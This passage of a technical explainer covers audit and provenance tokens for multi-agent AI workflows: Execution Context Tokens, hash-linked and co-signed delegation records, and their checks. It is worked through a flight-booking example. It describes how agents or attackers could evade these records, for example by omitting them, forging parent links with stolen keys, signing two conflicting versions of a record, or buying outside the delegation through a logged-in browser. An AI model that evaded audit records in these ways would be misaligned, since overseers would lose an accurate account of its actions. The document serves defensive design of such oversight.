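The profile doesn't make the inner names independently verifiable either. McGuinness leaves that to two companion drafts. In *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), a chain of signed receipts records which issuer added each actor. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) has each added actor sign for its own participation, which would supply the signature missing from the Token Exchange example.

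### Two searches at once

Suppose the booking agent now sends out two fare agents in parallel. Agent A uses a tax calculator, which contacts the first airline. Agent B contacts the second airline directly. The booking agent compares the two quotes and buys a ticket.

```
           +--> fare agent A --> tax calculator --> quote A --+
booking ---+                                                  +--> purchase
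agent      +--> fare agent B ---------------------> quote B --+
```

McGuinness limits each token to one linear delegation chain, so parallel delegations need separate tokens. Each fare agent receives its own token, with an `act` chain that runs from the user through the booking agent to that fare agent. Someone who holds both tokens can infer that the work branched, especially if the tokens share a `txn`, but someone who holds only agent A's token can't tell from it that agent B existed.

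The merge leaves even less evidence. The booking agent buys the ticket with the token it already had, which names the user and the booking agent. The token would be the same whether the agent compared both quotes, ignored one, or didn't wait for either. If the agent paid 900 euros for quote A when quote B was 120 euros, the user would want to know whether it had received quote B before paying.

The tax calculator doesn't appear because it passed on agent A's Transaction Token unchanged, as the base draft requires. Even the old accumulating `req_wl` listed only workloads that asked for a token. Agents can be missing for the same reason, and Raut acknowledges that `hop_count` is only a lower bound unless a company makes its agents request replacement tokens.

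The tokens also have no standard field for the result. `tctx` can show that the user wanted economy for at most 150 euros, but not what the airline offered or what the agent bought. Agent B's token doesn't prove that Agent B searched, since the agent could have obtained the token and then crashed.

Unlike an execution record, these tokens let a service decide whether to allow a request before it happens. The airline doesn't need to know about the other quote to make that decision, but an investigator does need to know about it. The parent links in Execution Context Tokens are meant to record such dependencies.

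### What delegation between companies requires

In the original flight dispute, authority passes from the user's agent to the agency and then to the airline. Reece's individual draft of August 2026 sets out ten requirements for such cases and deliberately proposes no solution. Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism lets a company verify the whole chain locally while supporting revocation and a joint audit. The tokens above compare with the requirements roughly as follows.

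| | Requirement | Do existing tokens meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The receiver can verify from the token that no hop gained authority | No. The issuer can enforce narrowing, but the token shows only the current scope. |
| R2 | A company can verify another's delegation without a prior agreement for that interaction | No. Transaction Tokens work in one trust domain, and the Actor Profile leaves trust between companies to separate arrangements. |
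| R3 | The receiver can decide without contacting the company where the authority began | Mostly. It can check a signed token with stored keys, but not whether someone has revoked it. |
| R4 | A stolen token is useless without its holder's key | Partly. Access tokens can name that key, but Transaction Tokens don't resist replay. |
| R5 | The receiver can verify that no agent changed the user's identity | Partly. Signatures protect `sub`, but the receiver must trust each issuer to have copied it correctly. |
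| R6 | A decision can depend on both the agent's authority and the user's rights | Mostly. `sub` and `act` identify both, and the service applies its own rule. |
| R7 | The receiver can check for revocation offline and knows how old its information is | No. Short lifetimes only limit the damage. |
| R8 | Companies keep tamper-evident records that fit together | Partly. `txn` connects records within one trust domain. |
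| R9 | The solution works with existing identity and messaging systems | Yes. These tokens build on OAuth and JWT. |
| R10 | A person can approve a specific action when it happens | No. The tokens have no standard way to carry the requirement or the approval. |

A token alone cannot fully meet the second requirement (R2). An airline that has never dealt with the agency could download the agency's public keys automatically, but somebody still has to establish that the keys belong to the real agency. Reece argues that companies need to do this check only once, because the agency can use its old key to vouch for a new one.

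Human approval (R10) is the most demanding requirement. For example, a user might insist on approving any ticket over 500 euros. That condition would have to travel with the delegated authority, and no agent in the chain should be able to remove it. The approval would cover one exact purchase and work only once. A refused request must not use it up, since an agent could otherwise waste the user's approvals by submitting purchases that almost match. Two implementers told Reece that their systems meet much of this requirement, but neither system carries the condition itself through the delegation chain. Reece suspects that current token formats can't express it. Reece also reports having an implementation that exercises all ten requirements, but has not yet published the details. Another individual IETF draft would return a person's approval of a challenged operation in a transaction token.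 Signed records of the authorisation decision could preserve such an approval.

All ten requirements assume that the agent has no way to act outside the delegation. But a user's agent might hold a token limited to economy fares and also have access to a browser where the user is logged in to the airline. It could buy a business-class seat through the browser, and the token would still pass every check. Reece therefore separates showing that a delegation was valid from showing that it governed the purchase. The user could prevent such a purchase by running the agent without access to the logged-in browser. The airline could also block agents from using logged-in sessions, but it would first have to distinguish an agent's clicks from the user's.

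## What an Execution Context Token contains and how one is checked

A delegation token can show that the booking agent had permission to buy a ticket, but not that it waited for both quotes first. The Execution Context Token (ECT) is an attempt to record that. The agent signs an ECT after finishing a task and attaches it to its next request. *Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows* (Nennemann, 2026) proposed the format as an extension to the WIMSE identity tokens.

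### The draft and its standing

Nennemann, an independent researcher, submitted the draft on 25 February 2026 and intended it for the standards track. It expired in August without a revision. In June, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed the draft only as related work, below the seven drafts the group was working on.

The timing was poor. At the group's March meeting, the chairs asked anyone with new ideas to "help finish what we have first" (IETF, *Welcome and Chair Updates*, 2026). The ECT was not on that meeting's agenda, and the IETF's minutes of the July meeting don't mention it. Someone may have reviewed the draft on the mailing list, but neither the slides nor the minutes mention a review.

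The only public work on an implementation seems to be XORwell's *Trails*, an open-source framework for agent applications that is in pre-alpha and has no releases. Trails' *ADR-0013* (2026), a design decision from April, adopts ECTs for the framework's activity records. It describes the ECT draft as its author's own IETF work, so it isn't evidence of independent interest. The design has three assurance levels that are not in the February draft. Records at the lowest level are unsigned, so they would not be ECTs under that draft. According to the project's manual, Trails' *Trust, Policy, and Identity*, this level is the default.

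There is no direct successor. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, August 2026) proposes a separate kind of signed record that commits to the record before it.

Anyone implementing the ECT now would also have to update it, because Nennemann built it on a combined WIMSE protocol draft that the group has since split into several documents. For example, the ECT draft's sample request has a `Workload-Identity` header, but the current WIMSE drafts use `Workload-Identity-Token`.

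### The fields of one token

Suppose the fare agent has finished its search and is about to send the results to the booking agent. Its ECT might look like this, with the two hashes shortened:

```
Header:
{ "alg": "ES256",
  "typ": "wimse-exec+jwt",
  "kid": "fares-key-12" }

Claims:
{ "iss": "spiffe://agency.example/agent/fares",
  "aud": [ "spiffe://agency.example/agent/booking",
           "spiffe://agency.example/audit-ledger" ],
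  "iat": 1796119230,
  "exp": 1796119830,
  "jti": "6f1c2a90-3d4e-4b7a-9c55-0e8d21b7f304",
  "wid": "b27d9e14-80c3-4f6b-a1d2-5c3e7f9a6b18",
  "exec_act": "search_fares",
  "par": [ "0d94e7b3-52af-4c18-8e60-7b1f3a2c9d45" ],
  "inp_hash": "k3V9...",
  "out_hash": "Zt0q...",
  "ext": { "example.agency.trace_id": "abc123" } }
```

The fare agent fills in every field before it signs, but it takes some of the values from its WIT or from earlier records.

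| Field | Where the value comes from | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| `alg` | The algorithm named in the agent's WIT | How does the receiver check the signature? |
| `typ` | Fixed text, the same in every ECT | What kind of token is this? |
| `kid` | The identifier of the public key in the WIT | Which key checks the signature? |
| `iss` | The workload name in the WIT | Who did the task? |
| `aud` | The names of the next agent and, if there is one, the audit ledger | Who should check this record? |
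| `iat` | The agent's clock at signing | When did the agent issue the record? |
| `exp` | Usually 5 to 15 minutes after `iat` | How long may a receiver accept it? |
| `jti` | A new random identifier (a UUID) | Which task is this? |
| `wid` (optional) | An identifier shared by all tasks in one job | Which job was the task part of? |
| `exec_act` | A short label chosen by the agent's developer | What kind of task was it? |
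| `par` | The `jti` values of earlier records | Which tasks did this one depend on? |
| `inp_hash` (optional) | A SHA-256 hash of the task's input | What data did the agent start from? |
| `out_hash` (optional) | A SHA-256 hash of the result, once the task has finished | What did the agent produce? |
| `ext` (optional) | Anything the company wants to add | Depends on the company |

The `iat` field gives the time the agent issued the record, here 10:00:30 on 1 December 2026. The ECT has no field for when the task began or ended, so the token would look the same if the fare agent had fetched its prices at nine o'clock and signed the record an hour later.

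The token also has no field for the outcome. A search that found forty fares and one that crashed could both be recorded as `search_fares`. In the Trails design, an agent stopped partway through a task still issues a record, with an `outcome` field set to "denied". An implementation that follows the February draft would have to put the outcome in `ext`, where other companies' software may ignore it.

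Nennemann recommends short labels such as `process_payment` for `exec_act`, partly to keep private details out of the record. But the flight dispute is about the fare class and price, which the label `search_fares` doesn't include. Those details are in the original input and output, which the token records only as hashes, so the investigator needs that data as well as the token. Nennemann suggests storing it separately, with tighter access. If the agency deletes it, the investigator has only a signed statement that the fare agent ran a search and got a result.

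The hashes cover the exact bytes of the data. If the booking agent saves the fare list with different spacing, the hash of its copy won't match, even if every fare is correct. There is also no rule for what counts as the input. A fare search might draw on the booking agent's request, a stored list of preferred airlines and the instructions given to the language model. One developer might hash all of this together and another only the request, and an outsider couldn't tell from `inp_hash` which they had done.

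The `jti` identifies both the token and the task, which makes records easy to link but tokens awkward to reissue. If the token expires before the booking agent receives it, the fare agent can't just sign a fresh copy. A copy with a new `jti` would look like a second search, and one with the old `jti` would clash with the first token if the ledger had already stored it.

Most companies already trace requests through their software for debugging, often with a system called OpenTelemetry. The `ext` field in the example contains an identifier from such a trace, so an engineer can find the detailed logs for the same task.

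### Why the agent signs with its identity key

An agent must sign its ECTs with the same private key it uses to prove its identity, so a receiver that can already check WITs needs no more keys to check ECTs. If agents could sign records with any key, the tax calculator could make a new key pair and sign a record in the fare agent's name.

The fare agent now signs both proof tokens and execution records with the same key, so a service could confuse the two. To avoid this, a service that expects a proof token can check the `typ` field and reject any token marked `wimse-exec+jwt`.

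Nennemann bans algorithms based on a shared secret. With such an algorithm, an arbitrator could not tell whether the fare agent or the booking agent had written a record. The ban also blocks a known attack on JWT software that chooses the algorithm from the token's `alg` field. The attacker changes `alg` to a shared-secret algorithm and forges a record using the fare agent's public key as the secret. The software then checks the forgery with that same public key and accepts it.

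The ECT contains only a label for the key, `fares-key-12`, not the key itself. An investigator therefore also needs the WIT from that day, but the draft only requires a ledger to keep the ECTs. A company that wants usable evidence should store each WIT with the records that depend on it.

### From a finished task to a checked record

The booking agent asks the fare agent to search, and the fare agent's software hashes that request. The search runs. When it ends, the software hashes the list of fares, fills in the other fields and signs the token. It then sends the fares to the booking agent:

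```
POST /fare-results HTTP/1.1
Host: booking.agency.example
Content-Type: application/json
Workload-Identity-Token: eyJ0eXAiOiJ3aXQrand0Ii...
Workload-Proof-Token: eyJ0eXAiOiJ3cHQrand0Ii...
Execution-Context: eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIs...

{"fares": [{"cabin": "economy", "price_eur": 120}]}
```

The first two tokens identify the sender of this request, and the third describes the task it has just completed. If the request draws on several earlier tasks, the sender can add an `Execution-Context` header for each. The booking agent must check each one separately and refuse the whole request if any fails.

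The draft describes the header only on HTTP requests. That suits a pipeline, in which each agent finishes its work and hands it to the next. But agents often call a tool or another agent and wait for the reply. If the booking agent got the fares this way, they would arrive in an HTTP response, and the draft has no rule for attaching an ECT to a response. The record of the search could still go straight to the ledger, but the booking agent might have to use the fares before seeing that record.

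When the request arrives, the booking agent runs the checks below. If they succeed, it acts on the fares and lists the fare agent's `jti` in the `par` of its own ECT.

### The fourteen checks

Nennemann lists fourteen steps for the receiver to carry out in order. They fall into seven groups.

| Group | Steps | What the receiver does | An error it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 1, 2, 12 | Splits the token into its three parts and looks for the right `typ` and the required claims | Someone sends a proof token in place of a record |
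| Key | 3–7 | Checks that the algorithm is acceptable, the key belongs to a known WIT and is not revoked, and the signature is valid | Someone changes the record after signing |
| Identity | 8 | Compares `iss` with the name in the WIT | The tax calculator signs a record in the fare agent's name |
| Audience | 9 | Looks for its own name in `aud` | Someone redirects a record meant for another service |
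| Time | 10, 11 | Checks that the token hasn't expired and that `iat` is recent and not in the future | Someone presents yesterday's search as today's |
| Links | 13 | Checks that the `jti` is new and the parent records exist | An agent cites a task that has no record |
| Storage | 14 | Adds the record to the ledger, if there is one | A valid record disappears after use |

Neither the key check nor the identity check is sufficient alone. In the tax calculator's case, the signature is mathematically valid and the key belongs to a real workload at the agency, so steps 3 to 7 succeed. Only step 8 shows that the key belongs to a different workload from the one named in the record.

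None of the fourteen steps compares the hashes with the data. Suppose someone who controls a gateway inside the agency changes the price in the request body from 120 euros to 1,200. The fare agent's token still passes every check because the token itself is unchanged. The booking agent could catch the change by hashing the body it receives and comparing the result with `out_hash`, provided the fare agent hashed the exact body it sent. This check takes so little computation that any implementation should probably include it.

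The receiver must reject a record if the store already contains one with the same `jti`, and the store may be the shared ledger. Read literally, this rule can make agents reject valid records. If the fare agent sends its record to the ledger first and to the booking agent a moment later, the booking agent must reject the record because the ledger already has it. The same would happen to the second of two agents that received the same record. An implementation needs to distinguish an identical copy from a different record with the same identifier.

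Receivers must also store the identifiers of recently received tokens to reject replays. *ADR-0013* sets aside space for 100,000 identifiers. If tokens last 15 minutes and the receiver allows another minute for clock differences, this space is enough for about 104 tokens a second. At a higher rate, the receiver would discard the identifiers of tokens that an attacker could still replay.

If a check fails, the receiver must log the failure and must not carry out the request. It should return an error that doesn't reveal which check failed, since an attacker could otherwise learn which task identifiers exist. A bookkeeping fault can therefore halt a booking. For example, if the fare agent's clock runs 40 seconds fast, its records will be outside the recommended 30-second allowance and the booking agent will refuse its fares.

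A request without an ECT may still go through, because the fourteen steps begin when an agent receives an ECT and the draft includes no instruction to refuse requests that lack one. Unless the company makes the ECT header compulsory, an agent with something to hide would do better to leave it out than to send a bad record.

An investigator can't repeat the procedure a year later, because the token will have expired and the investigator's name was never in `aud`. Nennemann says that records stored before a key's revocation remain valid as history but should carry a flag, and gives no other procedure for old records. A sensible procedure would check the signature, the name and the links as they stood when the ledger received the record.

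The time limits can also cause problems during normal work. Suppose the booking agent waits 20 minutes for the user to approve a fare and then passes the fare agent's record to a payment agent. The record has expired by then, so the payment agent must reject it, even if the fare agent had named the payment agent in `aud`. The booking agent would have to send only its own new record and rely on the ledger for the older one.

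### How large a token becomes

The draft includes a complete example, in which a clinical agent recommends a treatment. The token is 718 characters long if unnecessary spaces are removed before encoding. Its header is then 65 bytes and its claims are 407 bytes. JWTs use Base64url, which encodes every three bytes as four characters, so the header becomes 87 characters and the claims become 543. The signature adds 86 characters, and the two full stops between the parts add two more.

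That is small. A company that recorded a million such tasks a day would need about 700 MB of storage for them. (The two hashes in the example, incidentally, are those of the words "test" and "foo", which shows how easily someone can recognise the hash of predictable data.)

Parent links make a token grow quickly. Each one is a 36-character identifier with two quotation marks and usually a comma. Nennemann recommends allowing at most 256 parents, which take 9,983 bytes, or about 13,300 characters after encoding. The `ext` field may add up to 4,096 bytes.

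| Token | Claims (bytes) | Whole token (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| The draft's example, with no parents | 407 | 718 |
| The same with 256 parents | 10,390 | 14,029 |
| The same with 256 parents and the largest recommended `ext` | 14,453 | 19,446 |

Many web servers would reject the two larger tokens. By default, Apache and nginx refuse a header longer than about 8 kB, and Node.js allows 16 kB for all of a request's headers combined. If the other fields are as in the example, a token can list roughly 140 parents and stay under the 8 kB limit. An administrator can raise these limits, but a request between companies may pass through several servers that the sender doesn't control.

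Sending the parents' own tokens takes far more room. Without a ledger, the request must include these tokens for the receiver to confirm that the parents exist. If each token were the size of the draft's example, 256 of them would fill about 184 kB of headers, and Apache by default accepts only 100 header lines per request. Large merges therefore need a shared ledger, or at least a way to send the tokens in the body of a request.

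Few bookings will depend on 256 tasks, but a research agent that combines findings from several hundred sub-agents could easily reach the limit. It could merge the results in stages, with one record for each batch, so that no token had too many parents. Each stage should be a real merging task, because a record created only to stay within the limit would add to the history a task that never happened.

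### Why a record gives no permission

Nennemann writes that "ECTs record execution history; they do not convey authorization." A receiver must not treat the presence of a record, or a particular set of parents, as permission to do anything. If the booking agent sends the payment service an ECT labelled `approve_purchase`, the payment service still has to check the agent's identity and its authority to spend money. The agent chose that label itself, so if the label counted as permission, any agent with a valid WIT could approve its own purchases.

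Companies will be tempted to treat a record as permission to act. In the draft's main example, an investment bank's trading agent acts after a compliance check, which follows a risk analysis by the bank and a credit assessment by an outside agency. The bank would naturally refuse any trade that has no compliance record. That seems compatible with the draft if the agent still needs its ordinary permission as well, but accepting the record in place of that permission would break the draft's rule.

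### What the token leaves unbound

Because records and permissions are separate, an investigator may have trouble linking an action to the permission behind it. The fare agent may have worked under a Transaction Token that set a limit of 150 euros, but its ECT has no standard field that identifies that token. An investigator with both tokens can try to match them by agent and time, but this stops working once the agent handles several searches in the same minute. Nennemann notes that a WIMSE proof token can already include a hash of a Transaction Token sent with it, and leaves a similar link for ECTs to a future extension. Meanwhile, the agency could put the hash of the Transaction Token in `ext`. The fare agent's signature would cover it, although other companies wouldn't know to look for it.

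*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) starts with the authorisation instead. Before the agent sends a request, one signed record commits to the exact request that was authorised. A paired record commits to a hash of the request recorded as sent. Comparing the two could be more useful than an ECT in the flight dispute, since it could show that the agency authorised an economy booking and its agent then requested business class.

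The proof token in the same request isn't tied to the ECT either. Someone who controlled the agency's gateway could remove the fare agent's record, or replace it with another recent one that the fare agent had addressed to the same receiver, without invalidating the proof token. The agency could prevent this by using HTTP Message Signatures and having the agent include the `Execution-Context` header in its signature.

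The model and the prompt are also missing. Like the WIT, the ECT names only the fare agent's program. The company could add a model version to `ext`, but it would be the agent's own statement. `inp_hash` might cover the prompt, if the developer filled in that optional field and counted the prompt as input. The Agent Credential Attestation Protocol, a draft that reached the IETF in March 2026, instead puts a hash of the user's original instruction in the credential the agent carries. A user who kept a copy of the instruction could then show that it included "cheap" from the start. With an ECT, they might only be able to show that the fare agent received some input whose hash begins with k3V9.

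## How tokens are linked across tasks

If every agent correctly lists its parent tasks in the `par` field of its ECTs, an investigator can trace the whole job back from the last record, including the points where the work split or merged.

### A trade with four records

In Nennemann's securities-trading example, the bank's compliance agent checks the trade using the risk agent's analysis and the outside agency's credit rating, and then the bank's execution agent makes the trade. The draft shortens the identifiers, which would be UUIDs in practice. It has no timestamps, so the times here are only examples.

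| `jti` | `iss` | `exec_act` | `par` | `iat` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `task-001` | `spiffe://bank.example/agent/risk` | `analyze_portfolio_risk` | None | 10:00:00 |
| `task-002` | `spiffe://ratings.example/agent/credit` | `assess_credit_rating` | None | 10:00:20 |
| `task-003` | `spiffe://bank.example/agent/compliance` | `verify_trade_compliance` | `task-001`, `task-002` | 10:01:00 |
| `task-004` | `spiffe://bank.example/agent/execution` | `execute_trade` | `task-003` | 10:01:05 |

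```
task-001 (risk) -----+
                     +--> task-003 (compliance) --> task-004 (trade)
task-002 (rating) ---+
```

The arrows show the order of the work. The links run the other way, since each record lists only what came before it.

A receiver checks each new record against a store, which can be the audit ledger or the set of parent records that came with the request. It applies five rules:

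1. Unique identifier: no record in the store may already have the same `jti`. All four are different, so they pass.
2. Existing parents: every task in `par` must have a record in the store. The compliance record passes if both assessments are there, and the trade passes if the compliance record is.
3. Time order: a parent's issue time may be later than the child's by no more than a set tolerance, for which Nennemann recommends 30 seconds. Here every parent is earlier than its child.
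4. No cycles: following the links back must never lead to the record under test. From the trade they lead to the compliance check and then to the two assessments, which have no parents.
5. Trust domains: a parent should come from the same trust domain or from one with a federation agreement, under which each side accepts the other's credentials. The bank and the rating agency have such an agreement. Unlike the other four rules, this one is only a recommendation.

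The second rule is awkward without a shared ledger. To accept the compliance record, the execution agent would also need the rating agency's record, which it can accept only if the agency listed the execution agent in `aud`. The agency would therefore have to know, when it signed the rating, which of the bank's agents would later make the trade.

### Changing one record at a time

The table shows what happens when one of the four records is wrong.

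| Change | What the receiver finds | Rule that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's record never arrives | `task-003` lists a parent that is not in the store | Existing parents |
| The rating has an issue time of 10:05:00 | The parent is four minutes later than its child | Time order |
| The risk agent repeats its analysis and reuses `task-001` | The store already has that identifier | Unique identifier |
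| `task-001` lists `task-004` as its parent | The trade has no record yet | Existing parents, or no cycles if the receiver waits for the trade's record |
| The rating comes from a company the bank has no agreement with | The parent's trust domain is unknown | Trust domains, if the bank enforces the rule |

The missing rating may only be late. A receiver can wait for it, but must not treat the compliance record as verified until the rating arrives, so the trade can't go ahead before then.

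The compliance agent would probably detect the rating's false time before comparing the two records, because the rating would fail the separate check for records dated in the future. The time-order rule is still useful if the receiver's own clock is wrong. However, the draft's text requires the parent's time to be no later than the child's time plus the tolerance, while the formula that follows requires it to be earlier. A rating issued at exactly 10:01:30 would satisfy the text but not the formula. Because timestamps are usually in whole seconds, one implementation could well accept a real record that another rejects.

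The rules don't limit how old a parent can be. If the bank has a ledger, the compliance agent could list last month's credit rating as a parent and pass all five rules. The optional job identifier, `wid`, gives some protection, because Nennemann recommends rejecting parents from a different job unless the company's policy allows them. This only works if the bank sends its job identifier to the agency with each request. A rating that the agency issues once for many clients would fail this check.

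The cycle check may be unnecessary if the ledger never accepts a record before its parents. Nothing already stored can then depend on the newest record, so no loop can form. This matters for large jobs because Nennemann recommends that receivers stop after tracing 10,000 ancestors and reject the record if they haven't finished looking for a cycle. A team of agents whose records all led back through more than 10,000 tasks would then be unable to add another record.

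None of the rules tests whether the bank followed its own procedure. If the execution agent skipped the compliance check and listed only `task-001`, its record would pass. Nennemann suggests that outside auditors compare the graph with the expected pattern of work.

### Identifiers and hashes

The `par` field contains the parents' identifiers, not hashes of their contents. When the compliance agent signs its record, the signature covers the text `task-001` but not the contents of the risk agent's record.

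Suppose the risk agent signs two versions of `task-001`, one with the hash of a report that rates the trade low-risk and the other with the hash of a report that rates it high-risk. It sends the low-risk version to the compliance agent and the high-risk version to the ledger. The unique-identifier rule doesn't catch this if the compliance agent checks only the records it receives with the request, because the compliance agent and the ledger each have only one `task-001`. After the trade loses money, an investigator reads the ledger and concludes that the compliance agent approved a trade it knew to be risky. The compliance agent can produce the validly signed low-risk version, but its own record fits both versions equally well.

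The compliance record's `inp_hash` might settle the matter, but it is optional and is a single hash of all the input. The compliance agent had two reports as input, so its `inp_hash` wouldn't match either parent's `out_hash`. To check the hash, the investigator would need both reports and would have to know exactly how the agent combined them.

A hash link would look like this:

```
Now:            "par": [ "task-001", "task-002" ]

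With hashes:    "par": [ { "jti": "task-001", "hash": "Q7mX..." },
                         { "jti": "task-002", "hash": "b2Lk..." } ]
```

The compliance record would now match only one version of `task-001`. The ledger could check the hash against its own copy of that task and, if they didn't match, refuse the compliance record before the trade went ahead. The trade's record would contain a hash of the compliance record, which contains hashes of both assessments, so changing either assessment would break the chain of hashes. With identifiers alone, someone who had the risk agent's key and could write to the store could replace `task-001` without invalidating any later record.

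Hash links also give better evidence of order. An agent can choose an identifier before it starts work. If the compliance agent did this and shared the identifier, the execution agent could trade at 10:00:45 and sign a record listing a check that finished at 10:01:00. A receiver that waited for the missing parent would accept the trade, because the 15-second difference is within the tolerance. With a hash link, the execution agent could not have signed that record at 10:00:45, because it could not compute the hash of a compliance record that didn't exist yet. It could still trade early and sign later, since a hash link fixes only the order of the records. Hash links can't form a loop for the same reason. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for agents that run for long periods, relies on this to keep its history free of loops.

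A SHA-256 hash takes 43 characters in the encoding that JWTs use, only slightly more than the 36 in a UUID, but listing both would roughly double the size of each link. Hashing the whole token as received is probably safest, because it avoids the spacing problem that affects `out_hash`.

*Pollard* (2026), a design for controlling and replaying agents' work, is somewhere between the two. It makes each identifier by hashing the parent's identifier, the type of step, the attempt number and the inputs, and stores a hash of the result separately. Because the identifier doesn't depend on the result, the two risk reports could still share one if they came from the same inputs and attempt number. Each step also has exactly one parent, so the format could not represent the compliance check directly.

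### What hash links caught in tests

In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) built hash links into a system in which each agent does part of a task and passes on the rest. Each signed message contains a hash of the previous one. For work that branches and merges, they propose listing the identity and hash of every predecessor.

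Under their rules, an honest agent signs only one message for each step. If an auditor obtains two different messages that an agent signed for the same step, they prove that the agent broke the rules. The auditor can ask every agent allowed to work on the task for its copies. This detects a second version if it reached any honest agent, but doesn't prevent an agent from signing one. ECTs would need the same rule before a duplicate counted as proof of misconduct, because without it an honest agent that crashed after signing might restart and sign the same task again with a new timestamp.

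A broken link doesn't always show which agent is at fault. If the compliance agent reports that the risk agent's signature is invalid, the risk agent may have sent a bad record, or the compliance agent may be lying about what it received. Laws and colleagues attribute the failure to the link, so both agents are suspects.

The researchers tested a version without branches on teams of four agents, one of them malicious, that had to combine scattered pieces of information to solve each task. Signature and hash checks stopped four of the 13 types of attack while the work was still under way. All four changed the user's task or the account of earlier work. In the other nine, the malicious agent signed valid records of what it did, such as giving a wrong answer or asking another agent for its private memory. A language model that read the records named the right agent in 83% to 100% of cases, depending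 on the attack. However, the researchers had told it to assume that an attack had happened, so these figures don't show how often it would accuse an agent when there had been no attack.

### Links that both sides sign

A hash link fixes the content of the parent record but doesn't show that the parent's agent agreed to the link. Anyone who can read a record can hash it and claim it as a parent. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, August 2026) examines what happens when an attacker makes such a claim with a stolen key. The paper uses "parent" for the party that delegates a task and "child" for the party that receives it, whereas in an ECT a parent can be any earlier task, even if its agent delegated nothing.

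Liu and Yu want to be able to determine, after an incident, which company released a particular output and whether the company named as the parent really delegated the work. Each company, or "deployer", hosts its own agents and controls their signing keys. The runtime, the software around the language model, hashes every output and signs the record with a key that the model never holds.

The design assumes that the runtime signs exactly what the agent releases. The signing keys, the registry of approved deployers and the software that checks the records are also trusted. Everything else may be hostile, including the model, the results from its tools, the network and the records submitted for checking. The attacker can replay and alter records, but can't break the cryptography, take over the runtime or register a fake deployer. If a malicious web page tricks the model into producing harmful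 output, the runtime still signs it.

Liu and Yu compare three ways to link the records:

- Signed linked list: the child's record contains a hash of the parent's record, and the child's deployer signs it.
- Merkle-chain variant: the child's record contains a single hash that covers every record so far, computed in a way that allows short proofs about individual records. The child's deployer is still the only signer.
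- Co-signed DAG: the parent's deployer must also sign any link between two deployers. A link within one deployer needs only that deployer's signature.

For a co-signed link, both deployers sign the same data:

```
link = encode( protocol label,
               SHA-256(parent's record),
               child's record with its list of link signatures left empty )

link signatures = sign(parent's key, link), sign(child's key, link)
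```

The label prevents anyone from reusing the signatures in a different protocol. The list is empty at this stage because a signature can't cover itself. After both have signed, the child's deployer adds the signatures and signs the completed record.

If all keys stay secret, the three designs protect equally well against tampering with a chain. They all detect a false record that was inserted, a record moved from another chain, and a change to a record that already has children. They also detect the removal of a record from the middle, which separate signatures would miss because the remaining ones would still be valid. Each record includes a signed count of its ancestors, so a verifier can tell if any are missing. The count doesn't reveal a missing final record, because the counts in the remaining records are still correct.

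### A stolen child key

The designs differ when a key is stolen. Suppose a thief steals the booking agency's key and buys a business-class ticket. To make the purchase look authorised, the thief finds a genuine record from the user's agent, puts its hash in a new record and signs that record with the stolen key. The linked list and the Merkle variant accept the new record because the hash is correct, the agency's signature is valid, and neither design requires confirmation from the user's side.

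The co-signed design rejects the record because it lacks a signature from the company that runs the user's agent. The thief can't reuse a signature from an earlier booking, because it covers all the fields of that booking's record. Liu and Yu prove that a thief with only the child's key has a negligible chance of creating an unauthorised link, as long as the signature scheme and hash function are secure. The thief always succeeds in the other two designs.

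Co-signing doesn't solve every problem with stolen keys:

| Key the attacker has | What the attacker tries | Linked list and Merkle variant | Co-signed DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child's | Claim a parent that did not agree | Accepted | Rejected |
| The parent's | Change the parent's record after the child has linked to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One deployer's | Rewrite a run of that deployer's own records at the end of a chain | Accepted | Accepted |
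| Both the parent's and the child's | Invent a link between them | Accepted | Accepted |

The thief could also use the agency's key to ask the user's side for its signature. If the user's side signs every request that comes from a known key, the co-signature adds very little protection. Before signing, the user's side has to check that it delegated this booking.

ECTs have neither hashes in their links nor co-signatures. Nennemann argues that a single malicious agent can't forge parent references, because the parents must exist in the store. However, an agent could still claim an unrelated parent that does exist. For example, someone who stole the compliance agent's key could list a genuine rating that the agency had supplied for something else. Co-signing could prevent this, but the agency would have to sign the bank's compliance record, which the bank might not want to show it.

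### What the parent's consent costs

Liu and Yu built a prototype in Python and tested its verifier on 27,000 altered chains, all of which it rejected. This is good evidence that the code applies the intended checks, though the alterations came from a fixed list of attacks. Liu and Yu also measured the overhead of the records in several settings.

| Measurement (averages, except for size) | No records | Linked list | Merkle variant | Co-signed DAG |
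|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking only the links, at a depth of five, on a laptop | – | 0.024 ms | 0.073 ms | 0.499 ms |
| A whole task with a language model, on a laptop | 770.8 ms | 826.2 ms | – | 813.1 ms |
| Size of the evidence for that task | 0 bytes | 1,868 bytes | – | 2,096 bytes |
| Creating the records, on three cloud machines | – | – | – | 3.651 ms |
| Checking them in full, on three cloud machines | – | – | – | 5.015 ms |

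In the whole-task test, a parent agent found a child agent and sent it a request. The child called a tool and then used a small language model on the same laptop to write the answer. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks for each design. The co-signed tasks took 5.5% longer than those with no records, and the linked-list tasks took even longer, although they needed fewer signatures. Normal variation in the model's speed probably explains some of these differences. Creating the co-signed record took 11.6 milliseconds and checking it took 16.7 milliseconds, while writing the answer took the model 681.3 milliseconds.

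The cloud test used machines in three data-centre zones, and all 1,000 chains passed. It left out encrypted connections and the key-management services that a company would normally use, so a real exchange between companies would take longer. The prototype also checks one path at a time from the first record to the last, so the tests don't show how co-signing would work for a merge like the compliance check.

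Reliance on the parent's deployer is clearly a bigger drawback than the computation. The deployer must be online whenever another company's agent needs a link, and if it refuses or takes too long, the delegation fails. An outage at the company that runs the user's agent could therefore stop bookings at the agency. Liu and Yu suggest using the linked list within a company and queuing requests for links to other companies.

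The parent also has to sign late, because its signature covers the hash of the child's output. In the whole-task test, the parent signed only after the model had written its answer. The child can hold back a written answer if the parent refuses, but a refusal may come too late to stop the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. For such purchases, the agency should get permission before it buys and use the co-signature only to confirm the record.

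### Parents with revoked keys

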